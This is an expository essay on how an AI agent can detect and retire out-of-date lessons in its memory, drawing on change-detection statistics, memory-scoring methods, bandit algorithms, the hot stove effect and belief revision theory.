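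An agent that retires a lesson whenever an alarm goes off can retire a stale lesson late, or it can retire a lesson that still applies, which is a *false retirement*. The *detection delay* is the number of uses, or the time, between the change that made the lesson stale and its retirement. A lower alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false retirements.

Xie and colleagues give a limit on how good this trade can get. For a false-alarm rate of α per use, and for small α, no test can have an average delay much below

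|ln α| / D, where D = Σ f₁(x) · ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell the new results from the old. It is also the average rise of the CUSUM score per use after the change, which is why CUSUM comes close to the limit. In the example, D is 0.75, so the shortest delay is about nine uses at one false alarm per 1,000 uses, and about six at one per 100. Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only about three uses, so a strict threshold adds little delay when a lesson breaks badly.

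Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the failure rate goes from 10% to 20%, D drops to 0.044, and the shortest delay at one false alarm per 1,000 uses is about 156 uses. An agent set to catch such changes quickly will retire many good lessons.

False alarms also add up across a store of lessons. An agent that uses each of its 200 lessons ten times a month will retire two of them wrongly every month, even if only one use in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how hard it is to relearn a lesson and how much harm a stale one does. Following lesson A when it is stale wastes only a few clicks, so the agent can wait for good evidence before retiring it. Nine payments misdirected by lesson C would be far too many, and the payment service would still report each one as a success.

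All these figures assume that the agent knows whether it succeeded. Often another language model has to judge, and Prathama, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RefCon*, warn that such judges are unreliable on long tasks, where a run can look plausible and still miss its goal. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that storing runs chosen by a poor judge can be worse than storing no new runs. One of their agents, which plans a car's path, succeeded in 50.9% of cases when it stored only past runs that matched the known right answer, 40.5% when it stored no new runs, and 37.0% when a language model chose the runs to store.

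Wrong judgments also slow detection. Suppose the judge mistakes one success in five for a failure and one failure in five for a success. The failure rate of the lesson in the example then appears to rise from 26% to 56%, D falls to 0.20, and the shortest delay at one false alarm per 1,000 uses grows from nine uses to about 34.

### Lessons with short records

A lesson that comes up once a week takes three months to be used 13 times, and one about the yearly renewal of a security certificate takes 13 years. Many lessons in an agent's store are probably used this rarely, and the tests are almost useless for them. With δ at 0.05, ADWIN doesn't raise an alarm even when a lesson succeeds five times in a row and then fails five times in a row. With only five results in each part, ε, the difference in failure rates needed for an alarm, is larger than 1, the largest difference possible.

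An agent can detect staleness sooner by pooling the results of lessons that depend on the same thing. Suppose it has five lessons about the shop's administration panel and uses each once a week. If a redesign breaks all five, a CUSUM test on the combined record still needs nine uses, but they arrive in under two weeks instead of nine weeks. The alarm also points to the panel, which is more useful than an alarm about one button.

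Pooling delays detection if only one of the lessons breaks. With four lessons still failing 10% of the time and one failing 60%, the combined failure rate rises only to 20%. Detecting that increase takes about 156 uses, or 31 weeks, compared with nine weeks using the broken lesson's own record. An agent that can tolerate the extra false alarms could run both tests, but it would still need a note of what each lesson depends on to know which lessons belong together.

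Failures in pooled results also tend to cluster, but the standard tests treat results as independent. The MOA chapter notes that a fault in one component often sets off a burst of faults in related ones. If the shop's server is down for an hour, all five lessons can fail in that hour even though none of them is stale. Counting failures from the same hour as one failure would help.

### Memory Worth

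Most agents that manage their memory by results use a simpler rule than these tests. Prathama and colleagues count how often the agent retrieves each lesson and how often the retrieval contributes to a success. Once a lesson has been retrieved a minimum number of times, they remove it if the share of retrievals that contributed to a success is at or below a threshold. Xiong and colleagues use a similar rule to delete past runs. Combined with storing runs more selectively and removing rarely used ones, this rule improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything.

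Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, studies this kind of count in its own right. *Memory Worth* keeps two counters for each memory, one for the successful tasks in which the agent retrieved it and one for the failed ones:

MW = successes / (successes + failures)

If the agent retrieves several memories for a task, each gets a share of the result, either equal or based on how well the memory matched the task. A memory's score starts at 0.5. Keeping two counters instead of only the ratio lets the agent tell 80 successes in 100 uses from 8 in 10. In his experiments, Simsek calls a memory low-value if its score is under 0.40 after at least ten retrievals. For memories with fewer retrievals, he suggests using the average score of the whole store.

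Simsek proves that the score approaches the probability that a task succeeds when the agent retrieves the memory. The proof lists six assumptions:

- The joint pattern of retrievals and successes doesn't change over time.
- In every episode, the agent retrieves the memory with at least some fixed minimum probability.
- Given the history so far, whether the agent retrieves the memory is independent of whether the task succeeds.
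- Every result is either a success or a failure.
- A retrieved memory always gets at least some minimum share of the result.
- The chance of success when the agent retrieves the memory stays constant.

Taken literally, the independence assumption would mean that no memory is useful, since a helpful memory makes success more likely when the agent retrieves it. Simsek's discussion suggests a weaker reading, in which the agent's choice of memories is unrelated to other causes of success, such as how hard the task is. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the chance of success stays constant. A lesson that goes stale violates this assumption, so the guarantee holds only until the lesson goes stale.

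After a change, the counters mix results from before and after it. If the lesson with 90 successes and 10 failures begins to fail 60% of the time, its score falls towards its new success rate of 0.40 but on average never drops below it. Even if the lesson failed every time after the change, it would take 126 failures to push the score under 0.40.

Simsek mentions one remedy, an exponential moving average, which gives old results less and less weight, though the proof no longer applies to it. If each new result gets a weight of one tenth, eight failures in a row lower a score from 0.9 to below 0.4.

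The score did detect a stale memory in a small test with real text. One of the 20 stored sentences stated a fact about Czechoslovakia that was correct for the first 100 episodes and wrong afterwards. Its score was about 0.97 at the time of the change, fell to about 0.40 within a few hundred episodes and ended at 0.17 after 3,000. The memory had only a short record of good results to outweigh, and a keyword-matching program judged whether each task succeeded, so no agent's mistakes or misjudgments added noise to the results.

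### TEPA

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for recent results. The system stores each memory with a *conflict key*, which identifies what the memory is about, and a value, which is what the memory currently claims. For lesson A, the key could be "where this shop issues refunds" and the value "Orders tab". When the agent sees a refund go through on the Payments page, that observation has the same key but a different value, so it counts against the lesson.

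For each memory, TEPA keeps the number s of later observations that agreed with it and the number f that conflicted. It estimates the chance that the memory is still valid with a Beta-Bernoulli model, a standard way to estimate a probability from a count of yes and no results:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The added 1 and 2 act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps the estimate moderate when evidence is limited. A new memory begins as a *hypothesis*. TEPA proposes it only after three supporting observations, and it becomes *active*, meaning the agent can retrieve it, if q is at least 0.6. TEPA marks it *revoked* if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A revoked memory stays in an archive, and new evidence can make it active again.

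On its own, this estimate would be as slow as Memory Worth. If a lesson succeeds 20 times and then fails every time, its estimate after f failures is 21 / (22 + f), which drops below 0.3 only after 49 failures. So TEPA also revokes a memory if its recent success rate is below 0.34, once at least three results are available. If the recent window holds three results, one success in three is too few, so the lesson is revoked after two failures instead of 49.

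Such a quick rule can revoke sound lessons that sometimes fail by chance. With a window of three, a sound lesson that fails 10% of the time will have two failures close enough together to trigger revocation about once every 63 uses. Zhou and colleagues prove that false revocations become exponentially rarer as evidence accumulates, but their proof covers the lifetime estimate, not the recent window. A revoked lesson can come back, so revoking it by mistake does less damage than deleting it would.

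TEPA was tested on streams of 160 tasks in which the accepted tool changed without notice. Each stream had four phases of 40 tasks: a stable phase, light drift, a full reversal, and a return. One version of the test simulated the tools, and the other ran real programs on files. The table shows success rates during the reversal, averaged over 50 streams.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
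| Append-only (keeps everything active) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last-write-wins (keeps the newest successful value) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Reactive forgetting (clears memory after a failure) | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

To express how much worse a memory is than none, Zhou and colleagues define a *pollution index*:

(success without memory − success with memory) / success without memory

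A positive index means the agent would do better with no memory. For append-only memory with simulated tools, the index was 0.318, so stale memories prevented nearly a third of the successes the agent would otherwise have had. Switching off revocation in TEPA reduced its success rate from 0.950 to 0.211, which is strong evidence that its high success rate depended on revocation. Last-write-wins did badly because it replaces a value only after a new success, and the stale value prevented new successes.

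This probably hurt TEPA's results when the old regime returned. Over all 160 tasks, TEPA led append-only memory by 16.7 percentage points. Its 74-point lead in the reversal contributes 18.5 points to that overall lead, so TEPA must have trailed by about 2.4 points on average in the other three phases. It most likely fell behind when the old regime returned, because append-only memory still had the old value.

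The drift tests differ greatly from real agent work, though. Deterministic programs, not language models, made the choices, so a retrieved memory led to the same action every time and chance failures were rare. These conditions favor a rule that revokes a lesson after two failures. TEPA also didn't have to work out which memories were about the same thing, because a schema, a fixed format written in advance, supplied the conflict keys as combinations of task type, domain and input type.

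An agent that writes lessons in ordinary language would have to work out the keys itself, recognizing, for instance, that "Click Refund in the Orders tab" and "Payments now has its own page for returns" are about the same thing. Zhou and colleagues corrupted some of the keys at random to test how much wrong keys matter. TEPA's success rate in the reversal dropped to 0.908 with 5% of keys corrupted, 0.886 with 10% and 0.777 with 20%. A language model's mistakes in extracting keys may be less random. For example, it might consistently give two similar tools the same key.

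In a separate test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. It answered 89.0% correctly with TEPA, the same as with last-write-wins, and 58.3% with append-only memory. When the new fact is stated outright, keeping the newest value is enough and the statistics add nothing. On a version with a much longer history, TEPA got no questions right, while append-only memory got 35%. On a stream of changing user preferences, a variant of TEPA that tries out new memories first did about as well overall as having no memory.

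### Several lessons in one task

An agent often retrieves several lessons at once. If the task then fails, any of them could be at fault, or none. Working out how much each one contributed is called *credit assignment*. TEPA avoids part of this problem by using keys, so that an observation about refunds, for example, changes only memories about refunds. Memory Worth divides the result among all the retrieved memories, which can lead to serious errors in judging individual memories.

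Simsek simulated a very useful memory (utility 0.90) that always appeared with a nearly useless one (0.05). After 10,000 episodes, both scored about 0.49. The scores were still almost the same when the useful memory appeared alone in 10% of episodes, and they began to separate only at about 30%. The 30% figure depends on the details of the simulation, but the same problem occurred in the test with real text, where a sentence about Python lists that didn't help with the task kept appearing beside one that did, and both ended at 0.77.

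In the same way, a stale lesson lowers the scores of sound lessons retrieved with it. If the agent always retrieves lesson A with three sound lessons about refunds and the task fails because of A, all four records get worse at the same rate. An agent that retires lessons based on their scores would then retire the three sound lessons along with the stale one.

Hard tasks also distort a lesson's record. In another of Simsek's simulations, some highly useful memories came up only in tasks that usually failed. More useful memories then tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.33 between score and true usefulness, compared with 0.89 when the agent retrieved memories at random. Comparing memories only within the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, which is still weak. After a surge of difficult refund cases, a shop agent could similarly mistake a change in P(x), the mix of situations,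 for a stale lesson.

A direct comparison gets around these problems. In *ConMem* (2026), a model answers the same question twice, once with a particular memory and once without it, and an auditor then classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. *MemCredit* (2026) defines the credit of a memory i relative to a set S of other memories that the agent also sees:

Δ_i(S) = V(S with i) − V(S)

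V is the measured outcome, such as the success rate. The same lesson can have high credit in one set and none in another, so removing each lesson from the full set isn't enough to measure its credit. *MemCredit* gives the example of two memories that contain the same necessary fact, so removing only one of them doesn't change the outcome.

A stale lesson can also go undetected when the agent has two copies of it. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time without lessons and 10% of the time with either copy or both. Removing one copy leaves the success rate at 10%, so each copy appears harmless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging a lesson's effect over every order in which the lessons could be added. Each copy lowers success by 60 percentage points if added first and by nothing if added second, so each has a Shapley value of −30 points.

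Calculating each lesson's credit in full requires the success rate for every possible subset of lessons, or 16 subsets for four lessons and 256 for eight. *MemCredit* instead trains a model to predict the credit from a sample of comparisons between subsets. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) shows the agent at most one record at each decision, so a bad decision can be traced to at most one record. However, the agent loses any benefit of combining lessons, and a long task can still involve several records.

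These comparisons work best where the agent can repeat a task from the same starting point, as on a test copy of a website. It can't send Ana's payment twice to see which lesson was at fault. For work that can't be repeated, the agent could randomly leave a lesson out some of the times it would normally apply, and compare the results. But if it leaves out a lesson it uses weekly one time in ten, it will have about five results without it after a year, enough to detect only a very large effect.

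## Lessons that prevent their own testing

An agent that obeys a lesson to avoid something records only the results of doing something else. Lesson B, for example, tells a coding agent not to use a parallel test runner that used to deadlock. If the agent followed it 200 times before the maintainers repaired the runner and 200 times after, the agent has recorded 400 successes in 400 uses. The lesson's Memory Worth is 1, and a drift detector would find no rise in failures.

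Lesson B depends on comparing two ways of running the tests, but its record covers only one. By contrast, lesson A, about the Refund button, fails visibly the next time the agent uses it. Over months, an agent will probably catch most of its stale "do this" lessons while its stale "avoid this" lessons accumulate.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same problem in people and organizations. They called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

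*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023) restates their model. A decision maker chooses again and again between a safe option that always pays 10 and a risky one whose payoffs vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so neither is better on average. The probability p of choosing the risky option starts at 0.5. The aspiration level L, the payoff that the decision maker considers satisfactory, starts at 10. After each payoff O, the model makes these updates:

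p becomes p + 0.4(1 − p) if the risky option paid more than L or the safe one paid less

p becomes 0.6p if the risky option paid less than L or the safe one paid more

L becomes 0.5L + 0.5·O

Suppose the first choice is risky and pays only 2. Then p falls to 0.3 and L to 6. The safe option's payoff of 10 now looks good, so choosing it once lowers p to 0.18, and choosing it again lowers p to 0.11. After one unlucky result, each safe choice makes the risky option less likely to be chosen again. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because a decision maker who likes the risky option keeps choosing it and eventually gets a bad result. In the simulations, no decision maker who learned only from experience went back to the risky option after settling on the safe one.

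This can happen even when the agent only partly avoids an option. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected average of all the draws is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This is because a first average of +1 shrinks, on average, to about 1/6 after ten more draws, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. An agent that tries the parallel runner less often after a bad run will therefore still tend to underrate it. Denrell also proves that Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their sample, are right on average, but that most of them still underestimate the payoff under normal distributions.

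In these models the world stays the same and bad luck misleads the learner. Lesson B's agent was right at first, but then the world improved. Both learners lack the same feedback, so a lesson can go stale unnoticed even if the initial diagnosis was good.

Other people's experience can break the pattern. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, notes that friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise avoid. In the *Carnegie* simulations of paired decision makers, each could look at the other's results after a disappointment, and one of the two returned to the risky option in 122 of 500 runs. A coding agent could similarly learn from a colleague's agent that still runs tests in parallel. This won't work if all the agents share one memory, since none of them will run tests in parallel.

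Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor. An agent needs a way to retry what it has abandoned without constantly retrying everything.

### Rules that keep retrying

A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Upper-confidence rules solve it by giving each option its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then choosing the option with the highest total. The standard rule, UCB-1, uses the bonus

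B · √( ξ · ln t / N ),

where B is the largest possible payoff, ξ a constant, t the number of choices so far and N the number of times the player has chosen this option. The bonus of an abandoned option grows, but only with the logarithm of t.

Suppose a hung test run is worth 0, a run of single files 0.8 and a fast parallel run 1, and set ξ to 0.5. While the parallel runner is broken, UCB-1 tries it three times in the first 100 runs, twice more by run 1,000 and twice more by run 10,000. If the maintainers repair it at run 1,000, the agent doesn't try it again until about run 1,400. If they repair it at run 1,500, the next try comes at about run 4,000.

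Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyze two rules that forget. *Sliding-window UCB* counts only the last τ choices. It picks the option i with the highest value of

X̄(τ, i) + B · √( ξ · ln min(t, τ) / N(τ, i) ),

where X̄(τ, i) is the option's average payoff within the window and N(τ, i) the number of times the player chose it there. When an old trial drops out of the window, N falls and the bonus jumps. If no trial is left, the bonus is infinite and the player has to try the option again.

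*Discounted UCB*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, fades old results gradually. A result from k choices ago gets the weight γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. N(γ, i) is the sum of the weights for option i, X̄(γ, i) is its weighted average payoff, and n(γ) is the sum of the weights for all options. The rule picks the highest value of

X̄(γ, i) + 2B · √( ξ · ln n(γ) / N(γ, i) ).

While the player ignores an option, its N shrinks by a factor of γ at every step and n(γ) stays roughly constant, so the option's bonus grows until the player tries it again.

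With a window of 100 runs, the sliding-window rule tries the broken parallel runner about three times in every 100 runs, however long the agent has been working. Once the runner is repaired, the rule retries it within about 100 runs, and each success raises the runner's average and leads to more tries. The old hangs soon leave the window, whereas UCB-1 would keep them in its average forever. But the rule also keeps checking the slower method, running single files. With payoffs of 0.8 for single files and 1 for the parallel runner, it would still run single files about 17 times in 100.

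No rule can altogether avoid the losses from these retries. *Regret* is the payoff a player loses compared with always choosing the best option. Garivier and Moulines prove that, under mild conditions, a rule with regret R over T choices in a stable world must have regret of at least a constant times T / R in some world that changes. A rule can keep R small only by rarely trying inferior options, so it can miss a change between tries. UCB-1's regret grows like ln T when nothing changes, so its regret can reach the order of T / ln T when something does. No rule can keep its regret below the order of √T in both stable and changing worlds.

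In one of their simulations, an option with a 50% chance of success was the best except for a period of 2,000 steps, when another option rose from 40% to 90%. UCB-1 detected the rise quickly because it had little data on that option. When the period ended, it took a very long time to return to the 50% option. Both forgetting rules wasted much less time.

The designer has to choose how fast the agent forgets. The best window for the sliding-window rule depends on the number of runs and the number of changes to come. For 1,000 runs with two changes and payoffs of at most 1, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 118 runs. An agent rarely knows how many changes to expect, but setting the window from a rough guess is better than never forgetting.

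### When only part of the environment changes

Forgetting everything at the same rate is wasteful if a software update affects one tool out of fifty. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies an environment that stays fixed for a period, called a deployment, and then changes in a few places. The learner knows when each deployment begins and that at most a share ε of the environment may change, but not which parts.

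For each action in each situation, their algorithm works backwards through the record. It begins with this deployment's results, then includes those of the previous deployment as well, and so on, calculating a new confidence interval for the average reward at every step. It keeps the longest history for which a single value lies inside all the intervals so far. It separately runs a similar check on what tends to happen after the action. The algorithm can therefore use years of evidence for one part of the environment and only this week's for another.

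A simulated environment had 200 combinations of situation and action. Between deployments, four rewards and four sets of outcome probabilities changed. Over the last 40 deployments, the algorithm lost 28.2% less than a learner that used one common history length for everything. When only one reward and one set of outcome probabilities changed, it lost 65.2% less. A learner that pooled all past data got worse as deployments accumulated, and one that started afresh each time did poorly early in each deployment.

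This is a reason for an agent to record what each lesson depends on. An upgrade of the test runner then gives the agent reason to doubt lesson B, but not what it knows about the shop's administration panel. However, Maity and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the learner keeps sampling every action in every situation, which lesson B prevents. If the current deployment has no results for an action, the algorithm sets its interval to the full range of possible rewards. That interval is consistent with any history, so the algorithm keeps the old estimate. Separate histories preserve good lessons through a change, but the agent still has to retry the parallel runner to learn that it works.

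### When a retest pays

Let q be the probability that a lesson is stale, S the saving per use from dropping it if it is, n the number of expected future uses, and c the cost of a trial that fails because the lesson still applies. If one trial settles the matter, a retest pays when

q · n · S > (1 − q) · c.

For lesson B, S is 18 minutes. Suppose the agent expects 100 more runs and stops the parallel runner if it hasn't finished after five minutes, so c is five minutes. The retest is worthwhile if q is above 5 / 1,805, or about 0.3%, which is so low that the agent hardly needs to estimate q.

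Without the time limit, a hung run might block the machine overnight for ten hours, and the retest would be worthwhile only if q were above 25%. With the time limit, the threshold rises to 12% if the agent will run the tests only twice more.

One clean run may not show that the fault is fixed if it was intermittent. Suppose the broken runner hung nine times in ten, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance it has been repaired. That chance rises to 53% after one clean parallel run, 92% after two, and 99% after three. A successful trial takes no extra time, since it also completes the tests in two minutes.

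The agent also has to decide how often to retest. Let λ be the probability per use that a change makes the lesson stale. A retest every d uses costs c/d per use while the lesson still applies. A change goes unnoticed for d/2 uses on average, which costs about λ·S·d/2 per use. The sum is smallest at

d = √( 2c / (λS) ).

If λ is one in 1,000, the agent should retry the parallel runner about every 24 runs with the time limit and about every 258 runs without it. News such as a release note about deadlocks raises q and justifies an immediate retest.

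### Lessons about rare accidents

The calculation gives a different result for a precaution against a disaster. Lesson D is "Don't run the cleanup script during the nightly backup." The agent wrote it after one such run destroyed customer records and their backup copy. Suppose that waiting for the backup to finish takes ten minutes a night and that, while the danger exists, one run in 200 leads to an accident that causes 500 hours of extra work. Ignoring lesson D while it still applies then saves ten minutes per run but adds an average of 150 minutes of work.

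A clean trial is weak evidence here, because 199 out of 200 runs go well even if the danger remains. The chance of n clean runs in a row at an accident rate p is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the agent needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1/200, n is 598. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend a shortcut to surgeons called the *rule of three*. If n is above 30 and all n operations pass without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. By this rule, a limit of 1 in 200 requires 600 trials. At one trial a night, lesson D would take about 20 months to test.

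*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that drops a precaution of this kind. The hospital is short of beds with heart monitors, so it moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds. The first 100 suffer no harm, but by the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

A live test can rule out a danger only by giving it many chances to cause the accident. If the danger still exists, 600 trials have a 95% chance of causing it. Suppose the agent expects 1,000 more nights of work and would stop testing after the first accident. If lesson D is stale, dropping it saves 167 hours. If it still applies, the trials lose about 443 hours on average, after subtracting the waiting time they save. The trials would therefore save time on average only if the agent were already more than about 73% sure that the danger was gone.

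Even 600 clean runs would not by themselves justify dropping the lesson. Saving ten minutes a run is worth the risk of losing 500 hours only if the accident rate is below 1 in 3,000. Showing that takes 9,000 clean runs, or nearly 25 years at one run a night.

People often make the opposite mistake from Twain's cat. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* reports Erev and Barron's hypothesis that people give rare events too little weight because they rely on small samples of their experience, which usually contain no such events. Similarly, an agent that tried the cleanup script during 100 backups while the danger still existed would have a 61% chance of seeing no accident and might conclude that the script was safe.

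Bandit rules are unsuitable for lessons that prevent their own testing. These rules retry every abandoned option, and their exploration bonus is proportional to B, a bound that has to cover the whole range of possible outcomes. A worse possible accident therefore increases the bonus for retrying the option that could cause it.

### Evidence without live trials

A failed trial does much less harm in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no lasting damage. If a run takes two minutes, 600 runs take 20 hours of machine time. But the copy may lack whatever causes the accident, such as the real volume of data. Suppose the agent thinks the danger is equally likely to have gone or to remain, and that if it remains, there is a one-in-five chance that the sandbox can't reproduce it. Even an endless series of clean runs would then raise the probability that the danger has gone only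 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. Given the figures above, dropping lesson D makes sense only if that probability is above 93%.

The agent can reduce this doubt by first reproducing the accident in the sandbox with the old version of the script. It can also make the accident more likely, for example by starting the script while the backup is copying files, if deleting them then is the danger. If this destroys records in half of the runs with the old version, five clean runs with the new version would be good evidence that the script is now safer, because an unchanged script would produce them only 3% of the time.

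Such a test depends on knowing the cause, which is also useful evidence. If the agent recorded that the script deletes files the backup still needs, it can read the current code and see whether the script now waits for the backup to finish. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers how prior knowledge can supplement a record without failures. In a simple version of this approach, if the agent's knowledge is worth 500 clean trials, it needs to run only about 100 more. But the agent may have misdiagnosed the cause. If it blamed the script for a fault in the backup program, it could find the script repaired and drop a lesson it still needs.

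Records from other teams that already run the same script during their backups may also help. Six teams would produce 600 runs in 100 nights, without the agent taking any new risk. The *Carnegie* paper warns that people tend to learn from successful others and so see too few failures. The agent would therefore need complete logs from every team, including any that has since stopped using the script.

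One might object that retesting a safety lesson is reckless, because the agent has no accidents on record only as a result of taking the precaution, so that record isn't a reason to drop it. The numbers support this objection for live trials of lesson D. An agent shouldn't start such trials on its own initiative, regardless of who has the authority to retire the lesson.

The objection is much weaker against reading code, studying logs or testing in a sandbox, because none of these puts the real records at risk. Never reviewing a safety lesson can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent stopped installing security updates automatically after one of them took a website down. If the site can now undo a bad update within seconds, the precaution no longer prevents much harm, but it leaves known security holes open for longer. The agent can install the next update on a copy of the site, break the copy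 on purpose and check that it recovers.

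## Revising beliefs when evidence contradicts a lesson

An agent can sometimes learn that a lesson may be stale without retrying the option it abandoned. For example, it may read in the test runner's release notes that a deadlock has been fixed. This contradicts the belief behind lesson B, that the parallel runner deadlocks, but not the lesson itself, which is an instruction to run the tests one file at a time. Other beliefs and plans may also depend on that belief, and the agent has to work out which of them to give up. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem, *belief revision*, since the 1970s.

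### The AGM theory

The dominant theory takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences. Any sentence that follows logically from sentences in K also belongs to K. The agent can change K in three ways:

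- *Expansion*, K+p, adds a sentence p and everything that follows from it together with K. It removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K÷p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K∗p, adds p and removes as many old beliefs as it must to keep the set consistent.

After contracting by "the runner deadlocks", the agent has no opinion on whether the runner deadlocks. After revising by "the runner doesn't deadlock", it believes that the runner works. The *Levi identity*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi helped develop, builds revision out of the other two operations:

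K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

Here ¬p means "not p". To accept that the runner doesn't deadlock, the agent first withdraws the belief that it does, then adds the new belief.

AGM lays down six basic postulates for revision:

- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the agent believes the new information afterwards.
- Inclusion: the agent gains no beliefs beyond the new information and what follows from it together with the old beliefs.
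- Vacuity: if the new information doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent gives nothing up.
- Consistency: the new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: if two sentences are logically equivalent, revising by either gives the same result.

Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that these postulates describe rational agents, so a person or program that breaks them is not a counterexample to the theory.

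The postulates don't determine which beliefs the agent should give up. Suppose a coding agent believes that version 5 of the runner deadlocks and that its machine has version 5. Together, these beliefs imply that its own runner deadlocks. Then several parallel runs finish normally, and the agent accepts that its runner works. It must give up at least one of the two beliefs, and dropping either would restore consistency.

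AGM's method, *partial meet contraction*, finds the largest sets of old beliefs that don't imply the rejected one. Considering only the two beliefs the agent wrote down, one such set contains the belief about version 5 and the other contains the belief about the machine. The agent keeps the set it ranks higher. If it ranks them equally, it keeps only the beliefs they share, so it loses both.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, or how useful they are for inquiry and decisions. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. If p implies q, p can't be more entrenched than q, because the agent can't give up q and still keep p. Gärdenfors also held that laws of nature should usually outrank single facts because they explain more.

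By that standard, the agent would keep the general claim that version 5 deadlocks and give up the belief that its machine has version 5. This could be right, since an administrator may have upgraded the runner. But most lessons are general claims, so a ranking that favors general claims would also protect stale lessons. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory offers little guidance on where a ranking should come from. An agent could rank its beliefs by how recently and directly it checked them. If it read the version number from the machine this morning, it should keep that belief and give up the claim that version 5 deadlocks.

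### Being wrong and being out of date

An agent that gives up the claim about version 5 was wrong about that version, but it may give up the belief about the machine only because someone has since upgraded it. AGM treats both cases alike. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) argued in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* that they need different rules. They used *revision* for taking in new information about an unchanged world and *update* for bringing beliefs up to date after the world has changed. One of their examples of an update is the database command "increase Joe's salary by 5%".

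Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, works through their best-known example. Someone looks into a badly lit room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. A robot then puts the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise does nothing. The observer now knows the book is not on the table.

The information that the robot moved the book off the table doesn't contradict anything the observer believed, so by Vacuity an AGM revision adds it to the existing beliefs. The observer still believes that one of the two items was on the table, and so concludes that the magazine is there. But if the magazine was on the floor all along, moving the book would not have put the magazine on the table.

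An update treats each possibility separately. If the book was on the table, the robot moved it, and both items are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, the robot did nothing, and the magazine is still there. The observer can conclude only that the book is on the floor.

Let [K] be the situations that the agent's beliefs leave open, and [p] the situations in which the new information is true. The two operations are then

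revision: the situations in [p] that are closest to [K] as a whole

update: for each situation w in [K], the situations in [p] that are closest to w, all taken together

Revision would be the right choice if nothing had moved and someone in the room had reported that the book was on the floor. The magazine would then have to be on the table.

An agent can keep using a stale lesson if it mistakes a change in the world for a correction to an earlier belief. Suppose a coding agent runs test files one at a time because its parallel runs hung, and it knows the cause was either a bug in the runner or a low memory limit, but not both. If it learns that the runner never had the bug, the memory limit must be the cause, and the lesson still applies. If an administrator instead installs a new runner that can't have the bug, the agent learns nothing about the memory limit. The hangs may have stopped,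 so it should retry the parallel runner. An agent that took the new runner as evidence that the old one never had the bug would blame the memory limit and keep running files one at a time.

The distinction also affects how the agent should treat its past actions, because a revision casts doubt on every past use of a lesson, while an update casts doubt only on uses since the facts changed. If the agent copied Ana's phone number wrongly in lesson C, every payment it sent to that number went to someone else, and it should try to recover them all. If Ana gave up the number in May, the payments before May reached her, and the agent needs to check only the later ones.

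When an agent revises a lesson, it may also have reason to distrust how it reached that lesson. If the lesson came from misreading a hang that a full disk had caused, the agent may have misread other hangs in the same way. If the lesson was right until the maintainers repaired the runner, the agent's methods were sound, and the lesson would apply again if someone reinstalled the old version.

A contradiction alone seldom shows whether the agent was wrong or the world changed, but dated evidence can. For example, the agent could rerun the old version of the test runner under the original conditions. If it still hangs, the lesson was probably right at the time. Similarly, a message from Ana confirming a payment in March would show that the number was hers then.

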